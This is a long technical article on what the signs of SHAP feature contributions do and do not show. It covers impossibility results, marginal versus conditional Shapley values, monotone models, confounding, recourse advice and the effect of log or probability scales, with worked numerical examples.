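The result holds under four conditions. First, the explanation method must have the sum property. Second, for an additive model, each feature's contribution must depend only on that feature's own function and background values. The marginal version meets both of these conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up local slopes along a straight line from a reference row to the explained row. Third, the background data must include some values of feature j more than δ away from its value in the explained row. Fourth, the class of models must include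 functions that follow either pattern near the row and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks can represent such functions, but linear models can't. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for the conditional version but don't prove one.

The proof works by changing the model outside the range the user cares about. Suppose the explained house has 100 square metres, the user cares about sizes from 95 to 105, and the background is one house of 150 square metres. Model A predicts 270 at size 100, rises by 2 per square metre to 280 at size 105, then falls in a straight line to 250 at size 150. Model B also predicts 270 at size 100, but falls by 2 per square metre to 260 at size 105, then falls in a straight line to the same 250. The base value is 250 for both models, so size contributes +20 in both. Any rule based only on the +20 must therefore give the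 same answer for both models, although between 100 and 105 square metres A's prediction rises with size and B's falls.

The contribution of size can also be made negative without changing either model between 95 and 105. If both models predicted 320 for the background house, size would contribute −50 in each. Any contribution is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the row. With many background rows, the construction is the same, except that the slope of the outer piece must be chosen to give the required average prediction.

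The rule h can depend on the row's values and the background data, because the theorem fixes both in advance. Looking up the mean solves the problem for linear models but not here.

### How often the sign disagrees with the slope

A worst-case theorem gives no error rate for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated one for a very simple family with a single feature,

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They explain the row x = 1 and assume that xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 over the background data. The contribution then has the opposite sign to the local slope in 25% to 50% of the models. The proof also sets the background mean of x to 0, a condition that the proposition leaves out.

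For n = 2, let x have mean 0 and let x² average 0.6. Then

contribution = (a − 1) − (0.6a − 0) = 0.4a − 1, which is positive if a > 2.5

local slope = 2a − 1, which is positive if a > 0.5

For any a between 0.5 and 2.5, raising x raises the prediction, but the contribution is negative. About 30% of draws from the normal distribution fall in that range. With a = 1, for example, the slope is +1, but the prediction is 0 and the base value is 0.6, so the contribution is −0.6. A reader who also checked which side of the mean x is on would still get the slope's sign wrong, because x is above its mean, where a negative contribution suggests a negative slope.

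The rate depends heavily on the background data. If the mean of x were 0.7 and x² still averaged 0.6, the contribution would turn positive at a = 0.75, and the signs would disagree in only about 8% of cases. The 25% applies to one family of curves at one point, so it is not a general error rate for SHAP.

### The experiments of 2022

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on five standard tabular datasets. Four were classification tasks, predicting the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, and the location of proteins in *E. coli*. The fifth predicted a quantity, the age of abalone, a sea snail. For each dataset they trained ten small neural networks from different random starting points and drew 20 test rows.

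To find the true direction for one feature of one row, they made 20 copies of the row and shifted that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. If the average prediction was higher for the upward shifts than for the downward ones, they counted raising the feature as beneficial. They then tested the rule that raising a feature is beneficial whenever its contribution exceeds a threshold. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate as an ROC curve, on which guessing produces a diagonal line.

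SHAP's curves lay near the diagonal in almost all the experiments. Local slopes did much better on some of the tabular tasks, as did SmoothGrad and LIME, which average or fit the model's behaviour close to the row. However, these methods also often failed to beat guessing.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation than the theorem. The rule used only the contribution and ignored whether the value was above or below the mean, so it would fail for a linear model too. If half the rows lie on each side of the mean, a feature with a positive coefficient gets as many negative contributions as positive ones. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. The method generally did worse with a reference row of means than with one that set each feature to its minimum. No value lies below the minimum, so the rule no longer needs to account for which side a value is on. Even with the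 minimums, the method's curves were often close to the diagonal.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against taking a positive contribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, but weaker evidence about how much a careful reader could learn from the contribution and the feature's value together. They are also several years old and cover only small networks, not the tree ensembles that SHAP users often have for tabular data.

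### A contrast instead of a small change

Defenders of Shapley values can accept all of this and reply that this is the wrong test. Kumar and colleagues, who criticize the method, describe a set of contributions as an answer to "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. The local slope describes how the prediction responds to small changes to the row. In the proof above, models A and B have the same contribution because both predict 20 more for the explained house than for the background house. A contribution of +20 correctly accounts for that difference in both models.

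The defence works for additive models. With interactions, it's harder to say which contrast a single contribution describes. Kumar and colleagues point out that changing one input to its reference value is only one of the steps that the Shapley value averages. In the product model, with the row (1, 3) as the reference, changing x₁ back to 1 reverses the step of −1. The contribution of +1 averages this step with one of +3, which belongs to a row where x₂ is 3, but someone interested in the actual row needs only the step of −1.

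A second reply is that any brief explanation fails if the model can be complicated enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, last revised November 2026) support this with more general theorems in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They assume a user who knows what kind of model made a prediction and has seen the prediction for one row. They call an explanation informative if it can narrow down the patterns of predictions that are still possible on a random sample of other rows. This is a weak requirement, since excluding a single pattern can be enough.

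Marginal Shapley values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth but pass it for shallow trees. Slopes fail it for differentiable functions in general but pass if the functions are neither steep nor strongly curved. Counterfactual explanations, which name a nearby row with a different outcome, also fail unless there is a limit on how fast the function can change. Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from explaining arbitrarily complex models one row at a time, not from any particular method.

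A local slope is still a better guide to direction than a contribution. By definition, it gives the effect of a small enough change, as Bilodeau and colleagues also prove. Without limits on the model, it can't give the effect of a larger change. A contribution isn't guaranteed to give the effect of either. In both papers, the remedy is to know something about the model beforehand.

### What holds when the model never falls

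It helps to know that the model is *monotone* in a feature, meaning that its prediction never falls when the feature rises and the others stay fixed. Lenders often require this. For instance, one more overdue payment should not lower the predicted risk of default.

For such a feature, the marginal version keeps an orderly relation between the value and the contribution. Write b for a background row. The step for feature i, when the features in S are already known, is the average over all background rows of

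f(xᵢ, known values, rest of b) − f(bᵢ, known values, rest of b)

If xᵢ rises while everything else stays fixed, including the background data, the first term can't fall, because the model is monotone. The second term doesn't contain xᵢ, so it stays the same. So no step can fall, and neither can the contribution, because it is an average of the steps with positive weights.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this property demand monotonicity, after a rule for sharing costs among people with different demands. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) gives a short proof for a single reference row, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that the property still holds after averaging over many reference rows.

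The same expression constrains the sign when raising the feature never lowers the prediction. If xᵢ is at least as high as every background value, no step is negative, so the contribution isn't either. If xᵢ is at most as high as every background value, the contribution can't be positive. *Explaining Risks* (2025) states the general rule that a feature's contribution is at least zero if making the feature known never lowers the value function. As xᵢ rises through the background range, the contribution can cross from negative to positive only once, so a positive contribution means that xᵢ lies above a threshold. If raising the feature never raises the prediction, a positive contribution means that xᵢ lies below the threshold.

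In a linear model, the threshold is the background mean. In the curved house model, where price = size² / 50 and the base value is 228, the threshold is the size at which the price equals 228, about 106.8 square metres. The house of 105 square metres is just below it.

With interactions, the threshold can depend on the row's other features. Suppose a model returns x₁ when a switch is off and x₁² when it is on, with x₁ never negative. In the background data, x₁ is 0 or 2 equally often, and the switch is independently on half the time. An x₁ value of 1.3 then contributes about +0.15 with the switch off and −0.16 with it on, although the prediction rises with x₁ in both cases. Similarly, two customers with the same income could get opposite signs for income even if the model's prediction never falls as income rises.

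If the model is monotonic in a feature, the sign of the Shapley value shows whether the feature's value is high or low for this row and this background. The reader has to learn the direction of the effect from another source, usually a constraint that the developer built into the model.

Not every method with the sum property behaves this way. Chen's counterexample for Integrated Gradients uses the model x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂) with a reference of (0, 0). Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 1 raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.75. But the Integrated Gradients contribution of x₁ falls from 0.25 to about 0.19, because the straight line from the reference now passes through different points. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

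The conditional version can also break the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100x + y and a population in which the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common.

| Explained row | Prediction | Contribution of y, marginal | Contribution of y, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0 | 100 | −0.67 | +16.08 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 101 | +0.33 | −7.92 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 raises the prediction and the marginal contribution by 1, but the conditional contribution falls by 24. In this population, y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that x is 1, which adds 100 points to the prediction. Someone who saw only the conditional values might conclude that raising y lowers the prediction.

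Recent work has applied the monotone results to new settings. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) extends the requirement to groups of features, such as several counts of overdue payments, whose joint contribution should rise when any one of them does. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies the single-reference theorems to the wording of financial statements. If "strong" always makes a sentence more positive than "stable" does, its contribution is larger. These guarantees depend on the model being monotone, which is easier to enforce for numerical features than for words.

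### Signs as advice on what to change

People who receive an unfavourable prediction often want to know what to change. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to list the "principal reasons" when they deny credit. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), companies typically list the features that score highest under methods such as SHAP or LIME.

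Research on advice often uses the signs to choose which features to change. *TABCF* (2024), which generates altered rows that would get a different decision, treats features with a positive impact on the target class as good candidates for modification. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) assumes that a rejected applicant changes only the features that pushed towards rejection. It takes the direction of each change from a separately derived trend, such as that a higher income tends to help, and not from the sign.

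Keeping these two decisions apart avoids the most basic mistake, but changing a feature whose contribution is already favourable can still move the prediction further in the desired direction. In the house model, age already contributes +20, and making the house five years newer would add another 5. In the product model, x₁ has a positive contribution, yet lowering x₁ would raise the prediction.

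Cheon and colleagues tested the practice on lending data, using a measure better suited to the purpose. A feature's *responsiveness score* is the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In one of their small examples, the model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that feature scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. A single sign can't summarise the effect of the loans, because paying off one or all three would lead to approval but paying off two wouldn't.

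They found that SHAP can highlight features that offer no way to change the decision. For one applicant rejected by an XGBoost model, all four highlighted features were either impossible to change, such as age, or incapable of reversing the decision, such as credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use). Two other features, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could each have reversed it. Identifying changes that reverse the decision, which is what matters to the applicant, is harder than getting the direction right, because a change can improve the score without improving it enough for approval.

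A better reference helps with some of these problems. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes Ruth, a loan applicant in a German credit dataset whose predicted outcome is already better than the average of 0.7. Contributions measured from that average can't show her how to secure the loan. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference row that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as age. Those features then contribute zero, so the explanation covers only the features she can change, though it still doesn't give the effect of changing any one of them.

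Using local slopes instead of contributions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Vo and colleagues describe an insurer that scores risk as x² and a customer with x = 5, whose score is 25. The slope there is 10, so a customer who assumes it stays constant expects the score to fall by 30 if they cut x to 2. If the effort is as bad for them as 27 points of risk, the change looks worthwhile. But the score actually falls by only 21, to 4, leaving the customer 6 points worse off.

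They propose recommending a specific change and stating the prediction that would follow from it. The customer can then decide whether the gain is worth making the change. Running the model once on the changed row gives the new prediction and shows, without any Shapley values, whether that change raises or lowers the prediction.

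## Does the sign describe the model, the data or a cause in the world?

Running the model on a changed row treats each feature as though it could change alone, but in most data the features are correlated. Larger houses have more rooms, for example, and people with high incomes have higher credit limits. With correlated features, the marginal and conditional versions of the Shapley value give different contributions for the same row, sometimes with opposite signs. The marginal version describes the model, while the conditional version mixes the model with the data because it also credits a feature for what it reveals about the others. Neither version describes a cause in the world without further assumptions.

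### Two ways to average

The versions differ only in the value function. Write xₛ for the explained row's values of the known features, and Xₛ and Xᵣ for the values that the known features and the rest take in the data. Then

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

E is the average over the background data, and the bar means "given", so the conditional version averages only over rows that match the explained row on the known features.

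Suppose a model prices houses by floor area alone, f = x₁, and the data also contain the number of rooms, x₂. Both features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The house being explained is slightly larger than average (x₁ = 0.3) and has many rooms (x₂ = 1). The model predicts 0.3 for this house, and the base value is 0.

The versions give different results when only the number of rooms is known. The marginal version averages over all floor areas and gets 0. The conditional version averages over houses with that many rooms, whose mean floor area is 0.8 if the two features are linearly related.

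| Version and order | Average prediction along the way | Step for area | Step for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, area first | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Marginal, rooms first | 0, 0, 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Conditional, area first | 0, 0.3, 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Conditional, rooms first | 0, 0.8, 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

The marginal contributions are +0.3 for area and 0 for rooms, while the conditional contributions are −0.1 for area and +0.4 for rooms. Area is the only feature the model uses, yet its conditional contribution is negative even though the house is larger than average and the model predicts higher prices for larger houses. The minus sign means that the house is small for its number of rooms.

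Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for any linear model with two standardised features and correlation ρ:

conditional contribution of x₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) × (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The first term is the marginal contribution. The second term moves credit from one feature to the other, so it cancels out of the total. For the house model, the formula reduces to x₁ − 0.4x₂, which is negative whenever the area is less than 0.4 times the number of rooms, with both in standardised units. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the two versions give area opposite signs in about 11% of houses.

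### Crediting only what the model uses

The main argument for the marginal version, made in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), treats a model's inputs as the causes of its output. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value and leaves the others unchanged. Someone who sees a house with many rooms can infer that it is probably large, but entering a higher number of rooms into the model doesn't change the floor area entered.

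In causal inference, do(X = x) means setting X to x rather than observing that X equals x. Janzing and colleagues show that the average output after setting the known inputs is exactly the marginal v(S), which is why the marginal version is also called interventional. They stress that the intervention changes only the program's inputs, so their argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in real houses.

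In one example, two binary features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 half the time, and the model is f = x₁. For the row (1, 1), the marginal version gives x₁ a contribution of +0.5 and x₂ a contribution of 0, while the conditional version gives each +0.25. The credit to x₂ doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, and knowing x₂ changes the conditional average even though the model never uses x₂.

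Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They fitted a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements, and the fitting method set seven of the coefficients to zero. The conditional version still gave those seven features nonzero contributions. They warn that this could convince a fairness auditor that a model uses a feature it was built to ignore.

They also show that the conditional version is fragile when the software looks for exactly matching rows. If no other row shares any of the explained row's values, the first feature to become known identifies that row and is given the whole difference between the prediction and the base value. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same contribution, regardless of the model. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Accepting rows that nearly match helps, but then the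 contributions depend on how close a match must be.

The two conditional orders in the table correspond to two causal stories. In one, a builder fixes the floor area and then divides it into rooms, so area causes the number of rooms. In the other, a buyer asks for a number of rooms, which causes the area. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a variant that sets features one at a time and takes their causal relations into account. When such a variant also follows the causal order, it gives +0.3 and 0 in the builder's story and −0.5 and +0.8 in the buyer's. The conditional version is the average of these two results.

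Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it when features are correlated. This seems too strong, because the average prediction for houses with that many rooms is 0.8 whatever the cause, and some users only want to know what a feature's value reveals about the prediction. But the objection is a good reason not to read the −0.1 as an effect of floor area.

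### Respecting what features reveal about each other

The marginal version has to run the model on rows that may be impossible. Combining one person's age with another's documents can produce a ten-year-old with a driving licence. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's predictions for them may be meaningless, yet they count as much as any others in the average.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want v(S) to be the best guess of the prediction from the known features, meaning the one with the smallest expected squared error. That guess is the conditional mean. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional mean in 2017 but used the marginal average as an easier approximation. Aas and colleagues tried to improve this approximation, for example by giving more weight to background rows that resemble the explained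 row on the known features. In simulations with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all their methods beat the standard method once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

Janzing and colleagues, who think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, ran the opposite comparison. They took coefficient × (value − mean) as the correct answer for linear models and found the marginal version closer to it. The two experiments can't settle the dispute because each side measured errors against the version it already preferred. Aas and colleagues used the exact conditional values as the reference, and Janzing and colleagues used the marginal formula.

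Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested both versions on data where the right answer was known without using either formula. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model trained to detect these outliers classified every row correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest contributions. The marginal version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often. The test was especially hard for the marginal version, which splices rows together and so creates the same broken patterns that the model was trained to detect.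 A price model may be less sensitive to these patterns.

Their other argument is about models that behave alike. Take the two binary features that are always equal, and explain the row (1, 1) under three models:

| Model | Marginal contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional contributions of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | +0.5 and 0 | +0.25 and +0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and +0.5 | +0.25 and +0.25 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | +1.5 and −1 | +0.25 and +0.25 |

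The three models make the same prediction for every row that can occur, but the marginal contribution of x₂ is zero, positive or negative depending on how a model would treat rows that never occur. That information is useful to a developer who needs to know what the code does with x₂, but the three models are interchangeable for a customer, whose own row always has x₁ = x₂.

The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values matters when someone has a reason to hide a model's dependence on a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Aggregated over the data, the marginal value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models.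 An auditor who looked only at the marginal values might think the bias had gone, although almost everyone still got the same prediction.

So auditing can be a reason to use either version. An auditor can use the marginal version to check whether a program responds to the column for sex, and the conditional version to check whether its predictions carry information about sex, perhaps through occupation or marital status.

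### Compromises and current advice

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the marginal version's interventions without its impossible rows. Their value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ), X ∈ Z ]

where Z is a region of realistic rows. In practice, the software splices rows as in the marginal version, a classifier marks the unrealistic ones, and only the others count towards the average. A developer can then no longer hide a bias by changing how the model treats rows outside Z.

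The result depends on how strict the classifier is. In the binary example with f = x₁, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic. When x₂ = 1 is known, the only spliced row kept is (1, 1), so v({2}) = 1 and the unused feature gets +0.25, as in the conditional version. If every row counts as realistic, the method reduces to the marginal version. A feature's sign can therefore also depend on the choice of Z.

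The causal variants avoid averaging contradictory explanations, but they need a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. Chen and colleagues note that this graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications. They recommend the marginal version for studying how the model computes its output, as in debugging, and the conditional version for studying which information its predictions depend on. They cite a mortality model that doesn't use body mass index. The conditional version still gives the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. That would mislead a developer looking for a bug, but it could help a doctor who wants to know how the index relates to the predicted risk.

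For most tabular models, the marginal version is the more practical default. It only requires running the model on spliced rows, whereas the conditional version requires an estimate for every set of known features. Chen and colleagues consider training an additional model the most promising way to estimate these, though its accuracy is hard to check on real data. Marginal signs are also easier to trace. In a linear model, a negative marginal value comes from the feature's own coefficient and mean, while a negative conditional value may come from any correlated feature.

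The software doesn't always make clear whether it has computed the marginal or the conditional version. Chen and colleagues classify the tree method that SHAP uses without background data as an approximation to the conditional version, but Frye and colleagues found that its results roughly followed the marginal version. An analyst who wants marginal values from a tree model should therefore supply background data and mention this when reporting the values.

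### When the model has learned the wrong direction

A contribution can describe the model perfectly and still have the wrong sign for the feature's effect in the world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which is part of the SHAP documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained an XGBoost model to predict from eight features who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew every feature's true effect.

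| Feature | True effect on renewal | Direction in the model | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative | Customers with little need for the product get larger discounts |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | It rises with usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
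| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too weak | Calls lead to other interactions, which take part of the credit |
| Economy | Positive | Positive | None, because it is independent of the other causes |

The model has no column for how much a customer needs the product. Need is a *confounder*, a common cause of a feature and the outcome. Customers who need the product more are more likely to renew, and sales staff are less likely to offer them a discount. Customers with large discounts therefore renew less often, which makes the negative sign for large discounts useful for forecasting revenue. But a manager who cut discounts to increase renewals would get fewer renewals.

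In a smaller example with invented numbers, half of the customers need the product and renew 80% of the time without a discount and 85% with one. The others renew 30% of the time without a discount and 35% with one, so a discount raises the renewal rate by 5 points in both groups. The sales staff give discounts to 20% of the customers who need the product and 80% of those who don't. The renewal rate is therefore 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 35 = 45% among customers with a discount and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70% among those without. A model whose only input is the discount predicts these two rates, its base value is 57.5%, and a discount contributes −12.5 points.

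Now suppose the company records need and trains a model on both features, so the model can learn the discount's correct effect of 5 points. For a customer who needs the product and has a discount, the marginal contribution of the discount is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = +2.5 points. The conditional contribution is still negative, at −4.25 points, because having a discount suggests that a customer doesn't need the product. The conditional version therefore adds confounding to the explanation that is no longer in the model. The marginal version doesn't add confounding, though it can't remove any that the model has learned.

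### What an adjustment can repair

For advertising, Dillon and colleagues could correct the error because the data contained both confounders, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. They used double machine learning, in which one model predicts advertising spend from the other features and another predicts renewal from the same features. A final model then tests whether the unexplained part of advertising spend predicts the unexplained part of renewal. It correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

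The same method failed for discounts. It still estimated a large negative effect after adjusting for all the other recorded features, because need wasn't recorded. Dillon and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment in such cases. If the company assigned discounts by lottery, they would no longer depend on need. For sales calls, the remedy was to leave interactions out of the model, because the calls cause interactions and holding those fixed hides part of the calls' effect.

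An analyst who reads a sign as a cause has to assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the feature and the outcome. The model must also have separated the feature's effect from those of features that vary with it. XGBoost tends to produce simple models, and in the simulation its model used advertising spend as a stand-in for usage and upgrades. If the analyst wants the feature's full effect, the model must exclude variables that the feature affects. Some of the feature's variation has to be independent of the other features, or the model can't learn its separate effect from the data. People must also keep behaving as they did in the data, but customers who hear that everyone gets a discount at renewal, for example, may start to wait for one.

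Sarpong and Commey remark that studies rarely state the assumptions that would make contributions causal, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely. SHAP provides no way to check them, and only some can be checked from the data. Even if they all hold, the direction of the effect has to come from how the model's output responds to a change in the feature, not from the sign of a contribution.

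### The misreading in business research

For *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) went through over 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME until they had 150 that applied one of the methods. In 63 of these, or 42%, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. Another 15% used ambiguous wording. About three quarters of the 63 had appeared in leading journals. The percentages are rough, because Ragodos and colleagues judged the wording themselves and didn't draw the 150 at random, but the practice is clearly widespread. Researchers commonly claimed that a positive SHAP value means a feature promotes the outcome. Some went on to give advice, such as which services hotel managers should plan to satisfy their guests.

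To test such claims, they simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear rule for approval, then trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time. For 100 applicants, they compared the sign of each contribution with the true direction of the feature's effect. SHAP did no better than random numbers. For one married applicant, marriage had a negative contribution, although the approval rule favours married people. In 100 further datasets with independent features and no noise, the average share of correct signs was generally below half with more than 20 features.

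Confounding doesn't cause most of this failure. Ragodos and colleagues note that even a perfect explanation of a linear rule has the "wrong" sign for every value below the mean. They tried dividing each contribution by the value's distance from the mean, which recovers the coefficient if the model is linear. The signs became much more accurate for credit score and related features, but less accurate for marriage and for having a cosigner.

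The errors that remained after the division reveal more about the gap between model and data. In the simulation, married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner, so marriage helped both directly and through the cosigner. The sign for marriage was almost never right, though it was right more often in a version of the data without that link. A more accurate network also helped, but even one that separated approvals from rejections almost perfectly got some signs wrong. A model can predict accurately without dividing the credit between related features as the true rule does.

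Ragodos and colleagues also tried their remedies on real home loan applications, using the coefficients of a published regression as the truth. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean improved the signs for ten of the twelve features. The regression's coefficients are themselves estimates from observational data, so matching them doesn't establish a cause. Ragodos and colleagues advise researchers to use SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses about the data, and to test them by other methods.

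## How do the scale of the target and the coding of the features change the signs?

Two analysts can explain the same model's prediction for the same house, against the same background data, and get opposite signs for the same feature if one explains the price and the other its logarithm. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that contributions can inherit the unit of the prediction. But the software doesn't always explain the number that the user sees.

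### Standardised and reversed targets

Developers often standardise the target before training a model, by subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. If house prices have a mean of 270 and a standard deviation of 80, contributions of −20 for size and +20 for age become −0.25 and +0.25. Multiplying each contribution by 80 converts it back. Converting the base value also requires adding the mean of 270. Neither step can change the sign of a contribution.

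Multiplying the target by a negative number reverses every sign. A positive contribution means only that the feature raised the output, which is undesirable if the target is a cost, an error or a waiting time. For example, SHAP can explain the model's loss, a measure of its error on each row, and a positive contribution then means that the feature made the error larger.

Replacing a target with its reciprocal is riskier, because a contribution can keep its sign while the meaning of that sign reverses. Suppose a model predicts fuel use from a car's weight alone, and the two background cars use 5 and 20 litres per 100 km. Their mean is 12.5, so weight contributes −2.5 for a car that uses 10 litres, which makes the car look economical. In kilometres per litre, the background cars get 20 and 5, which also average 12.5, and the same car gets 10. The contribution is again −2.5 and both calculations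 are correct, but now the car looks wasteful.

### Contributions that multiply

Models often predict prices, incomes and insurance claims on a log scale, where adding a contribution multiplies the original quantity. With natural logarithms, a contribution of +0.3 multiplies the price by e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, an increase of about 35%, and −0.3 multiplies it by about 0.74, a decrease of about 26%. With base-10 logarithms, +0.3 roughly doubles the price.

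*X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) reports contributions as factors to multiply rather than amounts to add. A factor above 1 raises the prediction and a factor below 1 lowers it. Suppose a model predicts the log of price, the base value corresponds to a price of 240, size contributes +0.3 and age contributes −0.1. The predicted price is 240 × 1.35 × 0.905, or about 293. The +0.3 has no fixed value in money because it adds 84 if size is applied first and 76 if age is.

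The starting price of 240 is the geometric mean of the predicted prices, because it is the exponential of their average logarithm. The geometric mean is below the ordinary mean unless all the values are equal. In UCLA's *How do I interpret a regression model*, 200 writing scores have an ordinary mean of 52.78 and a geometric mean of 51.85. The gap is small because the scores vary little, but it can be large for prices.

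Sometimes the log scale is hidden. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) fits insurance claims with XGBoost's Gamma regression, which uses logarithms internally while the user supplies and receives ordinary amounts. In the additive version of the model, being female raises the log of the expected claim by 0.32, which is an increase of about 38% in the expected claim. A reader who mistook 0.32 for an amount of money would think the effect negligible.

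The scale can also depend on the explainer. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, SHAP's permutation explainer gives contributions in the units of the prediction, while its tree explainer gives them in the units the model uses before the final conversion. An analyst can check which scale applies by adding the contributions to the base value and comparing the total with the model's prediction. If only the exponential of the total matches the prediction, the contributions are on a log scale.

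### The same row with opposite signs

Suppose the log of a price is x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We explain the row where x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0. On the log scale the model is linear, so the base value is 0 and the contributions are +0.3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

On the price scale, the model is e^x₁ × e^x₂. The average of e^x for such a feature is e^0.5 = 1.65, so the base value is 1.65 × 1.65 = 2.72. The prediction is e^0.3 = 1.35.

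| Order in which the features become known | Average price along the way | Step for x₁ | Step for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 2.72, 2.23, 1.35 | −0.49 | −0.88 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 2.72, 1.65, 1.35 | −0.30 | −1.07 |
| Average over both orders | | −0.40 | −0.97 |

The contribution of x₁ has changed from +0.3 to −0.40, and that of x₂ from 0 to −0.97. They fell because the exponential curve is convex (it bends upwards), so values of x above the average raise the price by more than values equally far below it reduce the price. This makes the average price higher than the price at the average x. While x₂ is unknown, the average includes some very high prices. Learning that x₂ is exactly average removes them, so the average price falls.

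In this model, x₁ contributes positively to the log price when it is above 0, but to the price only when it is above 0.5. About 19% of rows lie between these thresholds, so their x₁ contributions have opposite signs on the two scales. The local slope in x₁ is positive on both scales, since a higher log price always means a higher price.

The base value on the log scale corresponds to the median price of 1, and on the price scale it is the mean price of 2.72. The row's price of 1.35 lies between the two.

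Taking logarithms after averaging doesn't restore the original signs. If the value function is the log of the average price, it goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.3 when x₁ comes first and from 1 to 0.5 to 0.3 when x₂ does. The contributions of x₁ and x₂ are therefore −0.2 and −0.5, which are in log units but have the same signs as on the price scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are only about 1.05. An analyst therefore has to know the scale on which the software averages as well as the units it reports.

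*Beyond Additivity* (2025) proposes learning a transformation from the data so that contributions add up better on the transformed scale. This may suit a model that multiplies its features, but the reader still needs to know which transformation was learned.

### Log-odds, probability and decision

Classifiers have the same problem. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, use a model whose log-odds are the sum of two independent, normally distributed features. They compare the model's log-odds, its probability, and a decision that is "yes" when the probability is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise.

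When both features in a row have their mean values, they contribute zero to the log-odds, but they still contribute positively to the probability if the average log-odds are above 0. For example, if the average log-odds are 1 and the standard deviations of the two features' effects are 2 and 1, the base probability is about 0.64, the prediction is 0.73, and the contributions are +0.07 and +0.02. Above a probability of 0.5, the curve from log-odds to probability bends downwards, so uncertainty about a feature lowers the average probability and learning that the feature has its mean value raises it, which is the reverse of the price example.

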